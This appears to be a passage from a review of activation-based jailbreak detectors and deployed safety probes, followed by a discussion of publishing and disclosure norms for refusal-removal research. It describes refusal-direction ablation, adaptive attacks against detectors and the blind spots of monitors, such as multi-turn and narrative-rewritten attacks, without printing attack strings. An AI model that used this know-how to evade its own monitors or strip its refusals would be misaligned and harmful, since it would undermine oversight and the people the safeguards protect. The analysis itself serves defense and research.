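Detectors that read activations have repeatedly failed against attackers who knew how they worked. In *Revisiting JBShield*, Derya and Sunar (2026) found that JBShield failed in this way, although its developers had reported no successful attacks in some settings. Derya and Sunar also built a replacement detector for Llama 3 8B.

The new detector measures how well a prompt's activations align with the refusal direction at several layers and token positions, which gives 15 numbers. Derya and Sunar recorded these numbers for 100 harmless and 100 plainly harmful requests. For a new prompt, the detector computes the distance from each group:

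d = √((f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ))

Here f is the prompt's list of numbers, μ is the group's average, and Σ describes how the numbers vary within the group. If the numbers vary independently, the formula measures how many standard deviations each one is from its average, then combines these distances as in Pythagoras's theorem.

Suppose the detector used two numbers instead of 15. Harmless requests average (−0.2, −0.2) with a standard deviation of 0.05 in each number, and harmful ones average (0.4, 0.4) with a standard deviation of 0.1. A prompt at (0, 0.3) is 4 and 10 standard deviations from the harmless averages, so its distance from the harmless group is √(16 + 100) ≈ 10.8. It is 4 and 1 standard deviations from the harmful averages, so its distance from the harmful group is √(16 + 1) ≈ 4.1. The detector takes the smaller distance, 4.1, and flags the prompt if that exceeds the threshold. It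 therefore flags prompts that resemble neither group, and lets a plain harmful request pass because the model can refuse it without help.

It caught all 164 prompts designed to evade JBShield at a 5% false-alarm rate, and 81% of them at a 1% rate. But the test included only 200 ordinary prompts, half of them harmful, so the 1% rate depends on one or two prompts.

The new detector needs no examples of jailbreaks, while JBShield needs 30 of each kind. Its performance should therefore depend less on whether an attack is already known, but it did worse on some familiar attacks, detecting 58% of PAIR's fluent rewrites, compared with JBShield's 77%, and 72% of AutoDAN's prompts, compared with 97%. It matched or beat JBShield on six of the nine standard attacks.

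Derya and Sunar then attacked their own detector with full knowledge of its design, calibration data and threshold. The best attack succeeded on 7% of requests, compared with up to 53% against JBShield, and took 13 times as many search steps.

They argue that changing the refusal signal at one layer gives an attacker limited control over later layers. Their measurements support this better than another explanation they give, that the attacker's goals conflict because suppressing refusal makes a prompt look unlike a harmless one. That conflict isn't obvious, since harmless requests also produce little refusal signal. An attacker has to match the normal pattern at every layer and position the detector reads. Because the detector combines all 15 numbers into one score, correcting a few of them may not be enough.

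Versions of the new detector that read only one layer caught between 69% and 98% of the 164 prompts. Those prompts targeted JBShield, so the comparison doesn't measure how much the extra layers help when an attacker targets the new detector.

SALO did similarly well when its developers attacked it. It flagged 84% of the prompts optimized to avoid it, and the attack succeeded 7% of the time. Many of the prompts that escaped detection had lost their original meaning. In both cases, though, the detector's designers chose the attack. Defenses that passed such tests have often failed when outsiders, such as Nasr and colleagues, attacked them.

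### Probes in deployed systems

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have all described activation-based detectors for their own products. Anthropic's are part of its Constitutional Classifiers, which guard against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In the 2026 version, a linear probe monitors Claude's activations as Claude writes and passes suspicious exchanges to a separate classifier. The probe's and classifier's scores are weighted nearly equally in the final decision.

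Cunningham and colleagues had to train this probe to judge unfinished replies, using labels that covered whole exchanges. Two conversations can start with the same harmless text and then diverge, with only one becoming harmful. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a 50% probability of harm for the shared beginning. Cunningham and colleagues instead weighted the training penalty at each token by

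wₜ = e^(zₜ) / (e^(z₁) + e^(z₂) + … + e^(zₙ))

where zₜ is the probe's score, averaged over the most recent tokens. Scores of −4, −4 and 3 would give weights of about 0.001, 0.001 and 0.998. If the exchange is harmful, the probe pays almost no penalty for low scores before the harm appears. If it is harmless, nearly all the penalty falls on the high score that would have caused a false alarm.

Probes need little extra computation because they use activations the model has already produced. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 operations per token, while a separate 4-billion-parameter classifier needs about 8 billion, roughly 20,000 times as many.

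The best probe let through about 1.4% of roughly 7,000 attacks by human testers when its threshold was set to refuse 0.1% of a collection of real chats. A classifier built from the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 did slightly better and flagged fewer harmless scientific questions. Combining the probe and the classifier worked better than using either alone. Their scores were less correlated than those of two separate classifiers, which suggests that the probe and the classifier make more independent mistakes.

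The table compares the system with versions that don't use probes. A serious jailbreak here is one that got detailed answers to more than five of eight test questions.

| System | Compute, relative to the older design | Serious jailbreaks found | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers (older design) | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| One classifier reading both sides | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
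| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The clearest benefit of the probe is that it cuts the added compute to about an eighth of what the best system without one needs. Anthropic says the new system would add roughly 1% to the compute needed to run Claude Opus 4, compared with 23.7% for the first Constitutional Classifiers. It also reports an 87% drop in refusals from the 0.38% rate published for the original system. But the drop is about a third when compared with the updated version of the older design in the table, and the two-classifier system refused slightly less often than the new one.

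The evidence that the probe improves security is weaker. At the rate found for the two-classifier system, 198,000 attempts would produce an average of 1.7 serious jailbreaks, and one or none about half the time, so finding only one could easily be due to chance. Experts outside the bounty program also found universal jailbreaks for the two-classifier system, though they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

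The 0.05% refusal rate comes from a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, from December 2025 to January 2026. Out of every million requests, the probe would escalate about 55,000 and the system would refuse about 500, so the later check cleared about 99% of what the probe flagged. If 100 of the million requests were attacks, at most a fifth of the refusals would be correct. Anthropic's summary describes the 0.05% as refusals of harmless queries, but the paper counts all refusals. The difference is small if attacks are rare.

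Google has deployed probes in Gemini to guard against cyber misuse, drawing on research by Kramár and colleagues. The researchers compared their selected probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash prompted to act as a classifier.

| Error | Probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms on ordinary coding requests | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| False alarms on legitimate security questions | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Missed short attacks | 8.6% | 8.6% |
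| Missed attacks in long prompts | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Missed attacks spread over several turns | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Missed attacks using known jailbreaks | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Missed attacks rewritten as narratives | 42.5% | 20.7% |

The probe cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run. It was uncertain in about 8% of cases, and when Kramár and colleagues sent only those to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the combination made fewer errors than either alone, though the margins of error were wide. They also say their methods don't significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

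OpenAI introduced activation classifiers with two of its GPT-5.6 models in July 2026. According to the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the system pauses a reply when the model's activations suggest that harmful content may be coming. A separate check then either blocks the reply or lets it continue. On a deliberately difficult set of examples, the whole monitoring system detected 94.8% of high-risk biology cases and 80.6% of cybersecurity cases. OpenAI doesn't give a matching false-alarm rate, and the detection rates don't show how much the activation classifiers contributed.

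AISI still found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity requests in every round of testing, often within hours. It had information about the safeguards that real attackers wouldn't have, including live feedback from the classifiers. OpenAI worked to block the jailbreaks AISI reported, but AISI expects further testing to find similar ones.

How much a false alarm disrupts a user depends on what the system does next. A short pause may matter little, but a refusal can stop their work. OpenAI lets users retry blocked requests on a less capable model. Similarly, the cybersecurity classifiers for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 switch flagged requests to the older Claude Opus 4.8.

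### Who can read the activations?

An outsider attacking a closed model can't see its activations or the probe's score, and usually learns only whether the system blocked the request. Copying a detector from an open model may not help much either. OpenAI trains its activation classifiers separately for each model because activation patterns differ between models.

Anthropic argues that internal representations are much harder to manipulate than a model's final output. But on open models, optimized suffixes change the internal signals. At least part of the protection must therefore come from the fact that attackers can't see how their changes affect the activations. Even that protection is incomplete, because AISI's automated attack on Constitutional Classifiers only needed to know whether the system had blocked an input.

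Someone running an open-weights model can leave out even an accurate detector, whereas hardening added during training stays in the weights until someone removes it.

A company that hosts an open model falls between these cases. Its customers can't switch off the detector, but they can download the same weights, build a similar detector and test attacks against it in private. Tests by attackers who know the detector's design are therefore more relevant to the company than detection rates on existing jailbreaks.

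## What do researchers publish, withhold and report to developers?

Researchers who find a way past a model's refusals have to decide whether to publish working adversarial strings, whether to release their code, and whether to warn the model's developer before publication. These choices matter more when the paper also explains why the attack works, because readers can use the explanation to build their own attacks.

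### Six papers compared

Five of the papers in the table have appeared in earlier sections. The sixth, *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Chhabra and Khalili, 2025), studies how compressing a model to run on cheaper hardware affects refusal. "Not stated" means the main text doesn't address the point.

| Paper | Code | Adversarial strings | Developers told beforehand | Ethical reasoning |
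|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arditi and colleagues | Released | One suffix, in an appendix | Not stated | Fine-tuning already removes refusals, so the method adds little risk |
| Ben-Tov and colleagues | Released, with data | Examples in an appendix | Not stated | Not stated |
| Winninger and colleagues | Released, with data | Examples printed | Not stated | Not stated |
| Huang and colleagues | Not stated | Printed for an open model, not for closed ones | Not stated | For research only; understanding attacks helps prevent them |
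| Ball and colleagues | Not stated | None printed; release not stated | Not stated | The work will contribute to safer technology |
| Chhabra and Khalili | Not stated | None printed; release not stated | Not stated | A similar method could make models less safe |

None of the six papers mentions warning a developer. The researchers may have done so without saying so in print, so the table can't show how often companies hear about attacks in advance. Huang and colleagues list OpenAI and Google among their funders, but that doesn't prove either company saw the results early.

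A warning would have been most useful in their case, because they attacked services that the companies could still change, including GPT-4o and o3-mini. Ball and colleagues attacked only open models, and nobody can update the copies that people have already downloaded. Winninger and colleagues also worked on open models and report "extremely poor transfer rates" for their suffixes, so the makers of closed models had little to fix.

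Huang and colleagues print suffixes that worked on Llama 3, but for o1-mini and o3-mini they print only the models' replies. They don't explain the difference. Leaving out the suffixes they tried on o1-mini and o3-mini offers limited protection, because those suffixes also came from Llama 3 and the paper describes the search in full. Chhabra and Khalili prepared several suffixes and tested their models with the best three. They print none of the suffixes, but they don't say they withheld them for safety, and they used them only for measurement.

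The ethics statements also vary in how much they explain. In two sentences, Ball and colleagues acknowledge that their work can strengthen attacks and express confidence that it will do good. Huang and colleagues write that their techniques are for academic research only, but that statement of intent doesn't restrain anyone else.

Chhabra and Khalili identify a specific misuse. Their paper proposes a repair for compressed models that have become less safe, and they warn that a similar method could weaken a model. The mathematics shows how close the two are. If the refusal direction has length 1, the repair multiplies whatever the edited layer writes along that direction by

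1 + α

Anyone who understands the repair also understands the attack, because both depend on the value of α. A small positive α strengthens refusal. Setting α to −1 reduces the component along the refusal direction to zero, which is what the edit by Arditi and colleagues does throughout the model.

### Did a $5 method only marginally lower the bar?

Arditi and colleagues give the most developed argument of the six. They estimate that their method can remove refusals from a 70-billion-parameter model for less than $5 of computing. They acknowledge that it is simpler than fine-tuning because it needs no training and no examples of harmful answers. But fine-tuning could already remove refusals, so they conclude that the method "marginally lowers the bar" and doesn't substantially change the risk of releasing a model's weights.

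The saving was indeed small. Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish had reported in *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* (2023) that they removed refusals from models of up to 70 billion parameters on a budget of under $200, and an extra $195 wouldn't have stopped a criminal group that wanted such a model.

The argument is weaker for people who lack skill or patience rather than money. Suppose that 10,000 people want a model without refusals, that 1% of them would fine-tune one, and that 20% would use an easier method. The easier method raises the number who make one from 100 to 2,000, even though it gives the original 100 nothing new. But one person can fine-tune a model and share it with all 10,000, so the easier method's effect depends on whether somebody would have done this for each new model, and how soon. The thousands of edited models now online suggest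 that the easier method made a difference, and one of the project's supervisors later conceded that it did.

Publishing a method for editing refusal out of a model can create risks beyond the edit itself. Arditi and colleagues considered what their method would do to open models and noted that it requires access to the weights. But they also published the finding behind the method, the refusal direction, which Huang and colleagues later used to attack closed models. An assessment limited to the weight edit leaves out this attack, but it also leaves out the defenses that other researchers built on the same direction, so the omission doesn't show that publishing was a mistake.

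The comparison with existing methods also hides gradual change, because it measures each new attack only against recent ones. If each of ten papers reduces the resources an attack needs by 30%, researchers can fairly describe each contribution as modest. Together, the ten papers reduce the resources needed to 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%, of the original amount.

The best argument for publishing is that withholding the method in 2024 would probably only have delayed its appearance. Arditi and colleagues cite several earlier studies that changed refusal by adding vectors to activations or switching off selected neurons, and two of the team had posted their first experiments online in 2023.

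Evidence about users could settle more of this than further argument. The claim would be weaker if many people who misuse edited models could not fine-tune one, or if edited versions of new models appeared much sooner than fine-tuned ones. The stakes also depend on what open models can do. Arditi and colleagues describe the risk from the models of 2024 as relatively low but expect that it could become significant, so the same small reduction in effort could matter more for a later model.

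### Coordinated disclosure

The standard way to handle newly discovered software flaws is called coordinated disclosure. The finder reports the flaw privately to the software's maker, and the two agree on a publication date. The maker prepares a fix in the meantime, so users can install it by the time attackers read about the problem. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for such flaws, normally allows makers 90 days. When a flaw affects many products, an organization such as the CERT Coordination Center passes the report to all the companies involved.

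The benefit comes from shortening the period in which attackers know about a flaw and users can't protect themselves:

exposure = date of the fix − date of publication

If a developer needs 60 days to fix a flaw, publishing it immediately leaves users exposed for those 60 days. Waiting 90 days to publish avoids this, provided that no attacker finds the flaw independently. With open weights, the developer can release a safer version, but attackers can keep using the old one indefinitely, so delaying publication only postpones the exposure.

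Findings about refusal also lack a single fix. A company can quickly block a particular jailbreak suffix, but the finding that one direction controls refusal describes how the whole model works. Changing that takes new training, and the defenses researchers have tried reduce the weakness without removing it. When OpenAI opened its bug bounty program in 2023, it excluded jailbreaks largely for this reason, explaining that model safety problems aren't separate bugs it can fix directly.

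Researchers can also find it hard to decide whom to tell. Arditi and colleagues found the refusal direction in 13 models from Alibaba, 01.AI, Google and Meta. Warning four companies is practical, but other people have adapted and redistributed those models, and no list of those people exists.

Some of the adapted copies may need their own fix. Chhabra and Khalili compared two ways of compressing Llama 2 7B. Quantization, which stores each weight with less precision, barely changed the refusal direction (its cosine similarity to the original was 0.996). Pruning, which sets the least important weights to zero, changed it much more (0.34 to 0.54). A single direction still controlled refusal in every compressed model they tested. A defense that monitors the original direction could therefore fail on a pruned copy, even though the copy has the same weakness.

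### What happened when researchers warned companies in 2023

Zou and colleagues followed the model for disclosing software vulnerabilities as far as they could when they published GCG. They shared preliminary results with four AI companies beforehand, told readers that some of the printed examples would probably stop working, and released their code. They justified publication partly by arguing that the techniques were straightforward and that any determined team would have discovered them.

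The warning gave the companies time to block known strings, but not a general solution. Zou and colleagues said at the time that it was unclear whether one existed. In 2025, Huang and colleagues still found a GCG suffix that worked on most of their requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo.

Private fixes can also make later research harder to interpret. Meade and colleagues, for example, couldn't tell whether GPT-4 resisted their suffixes or OpenAI had blocked them. If developers published a short notice when they changed a safeguard, even without details, researchers could at least tell whether their tests came before or after the change.

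### Proposals for reporting AI flaws

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system for reporting flaws in general-purpose AI. Outside researchers would use a standard form and follow agreed rules of conduct. Developers would accept reports about a broad range of flaws, including jailbreaks, and promise not to punish people who test their systems in good faith. A shared service would pass each report to everyone the flaw might affect.

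The promise of protection matters because developers' terms of service commonly forbid users to get around safeguards, so a researcher who tests a closed model without permission can lose the account needed for the work. The coordination service would help with attacks that transfer between models, since a suffix developed on Llama could affect models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic at once.

The proposal suits a working jailbreak better than an explanation of why one works. A report on a jailbreak can include the affected system, the prompt and the reply. If researchers find something about attention in small open models, they have no affected service to name until someone turns the finding into an attack that transfers. No reporting system can recall open weights, but researchers could use one to warn a developer before the next release and tell companies that host the current model to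 add filters.

Some developers have widened their own programs. In 2024, Anthropic began inviting researchers to look for universal jailbreaks, with rewards of up to $15,000. In 2025, OpenAI offered to pay for universal jailbreaks of its biology safeguards and required participants to sign a non-disclosure agreement. Such an agreement gives the company time to respond but can keep other developers from learning about a weakness their models share. These programs also pay for successful attacks, so a researcher who can explain why attacks work but hasn't broken the company's own product may have nothing to submit.

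### What conferences require

Conferences influence disclosure because researchers want their papers accepted. NeurIPS, where Arditi and colleagues published in 2024, requires researchers to complete a checklist about code, harmful uses and safeguards on risky releases. They can answer "no" to a question and explain why. The safeguards question covers models and datasets with a high risk of misuse, so it doesn't clearly apply to a paper whose main risk is the method it describes.

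ICML, another large machine-learning conference, has required an impact statement since 2024 but lets authors use a stock sentence if they see nothing that needs special discussion. Major security conferences go further, expecting authors who find a vulnerability to explain how they have handled disclosure and allowing reviewers to raise ethical objections to a paper.

A paper about jailbreaks could go to either kind of conference, so similar work can face different requirements. Machine-learning conferences encourage authors to release code so that others can check the results. They also ask authors to consider misuse, but their rules leave each team to decide what to do when the two conflict. The mix of practices in the six papers is about what one would expect from such rules.

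### The case for and against publishing

Hobbhahn and Chan (2023) set out an early version of the debate in *Should We Publish Mechanistic Interpretability Research?* They worried that understanding neural networks might help companies build more powerful models faster than it helped make them safe, and were less concerned about jailbreaks. They concluded that no single rule suits all the work. They recommended publishing findings widely when they mostly help safety, and showing findings with more dangerous uses to a small group of trusted people first.

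Researchers can apply the same test to jailbreaks by comparing how much a finding helps defenders with how much it helps attackers, but this comparison is hard to make in advance. When the work on the refusal direction came out in 2024, neither the researchers nor a committee reviewing the paper could have known that others would use it to train more resistant models, detect adversarial suffixes and improve attacks on closed systems.

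Supporters of open publication can cite the defenses that other researchers built using the refusal direction. Yu and colleagues at Meta used it in training, and Derya and Sunar used it in a detector. If researchers had shared the finding only privately, they would have had to include both teams before anyone knew they would contribute. Public work also attracts criticism and new researchers, which Hobbhahn and Chan counted among the main benefits of publishing.

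Released material also lets others correct mistakes. Akar could rescore the outputs of Winninger and colleagues to check their success rates. Huang and colleagues thank the developers of SCAV, a rival attack, for releasing their code, which let them reproduce the attack with confidence. Without the code, readers might not have learned that SCAV sometimes did as well as an attack based on the refusal direction.

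Winninger and colleagues add that fast attacks let researchers generate many jailbreaks and study them systematically. This could improve defenses if someone does the study, but the speed is equally useful to someone who only wants to jailbreak a model.

One argument against publication is that attackers can act on a finding sooner than developers can. An attacker can try a new method on an open model the day it appears, while a developer has to test a defense, check that it doesn't make the model refuse too much, and include it in a later release. Researchers also can't take back a published finding if it turns out to be more dangerous than they expected.

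Much of the disagreement is therefore about how soon others would have made the same discovery. Withholding a finding that others would make within a few months deprives defenders of information and gains little, but withholding one that would take others several years could protect a whole generation of models. The earlier studies suggest that others would soon have found the refusal direction, but researchers rarely have such good evidence of how close their competitors are.

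### Delay, partial release and published defenses

Researchers can also choose an option between full publication and silence, such as delaying publication. A delay helps only if somebody uses the time to protect models. The developer of a closed model can add a filter or retrain the model. The developer of an open model can change the next release, and hosting companies can prepare safeguards for the current release.

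The risk of waiting is that an attacker finds the method anyway. If independent discoveries happen at random at an average rate of λ per year, the chance that nobody else has made the discovery after t years is

e^(−λt)

If other people independently discover a finding at an average rate of once a year, the chance that nobody else has found it is about 78% after three months and 37% after a year. A delay of a few months would therefore usually achieve its purpose, but a delay of several years would mostly keep the finding from people who don't have it yet, including defenders. The real rate is unknown and probably rises once related papers appear.

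Partial release works best when the missing part is hard to replace, and suffixes are only moderately hard to replace. Huang and colleagues found that fewer than 10% of suffixes worked widely. If the share were 5%, someone who made 50 suffixes would have a 92% chance (1 − 0.95⁵⁰) of getting at least one that worked widely. Withholding the suffixes stops people who would only copy and paste, but a capable attacker with the published method needs little more than some computing time to replace them.

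Withholding code has a similar effect, and it may offer less protection than it used to. Ball and colleagues acknowledge help with editing and coding from Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4 and GPT-5. Attackers can get such help too, which makes it easier to rebuild a method from its description. Removing the refusal direction is so simple that the description gives readers most of what they need, so withholding the code would have achieved little.

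Researchers could instead give the strings and outputs to people who agree not to redistribute them. Those people could then check the success rates, as Akar did, without the strings becoming public. Someone would have to decide who qualifies, and admitting only large laboratories would exclude many of the academics who have found errors in published results.

Two of the six papers come closest to publishing a defense with the attack. Ben-Tov and colleagues present both a stronger suffix search and a way to weaken such suffixes. But the defense protects only models whose operators switch it on, and the paper doesn't test it against adaptive attacks.

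Chhabra and Khalili offer a way to repair models that pruning has unintentionally made less safe. In one setting, pruning raised the success rate of suffixes on Llama 2 7B from 9% to 24%, and the repair lowered it to about 14%. Scores on five general benchmarks changed by no more than two points across the repaired models. The safety test used 100 requests and counted any reply without a refusal phrase as a successful attack, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

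People who compress a model for ordinary use want the smaller model to behave like the original, so they have a reason to apply such a repair. Publishing it can therefore help even when the weights are open. It does not stop someone who wants to remove the refusals, because they can reverse the repair or start from an unrepaired copy.
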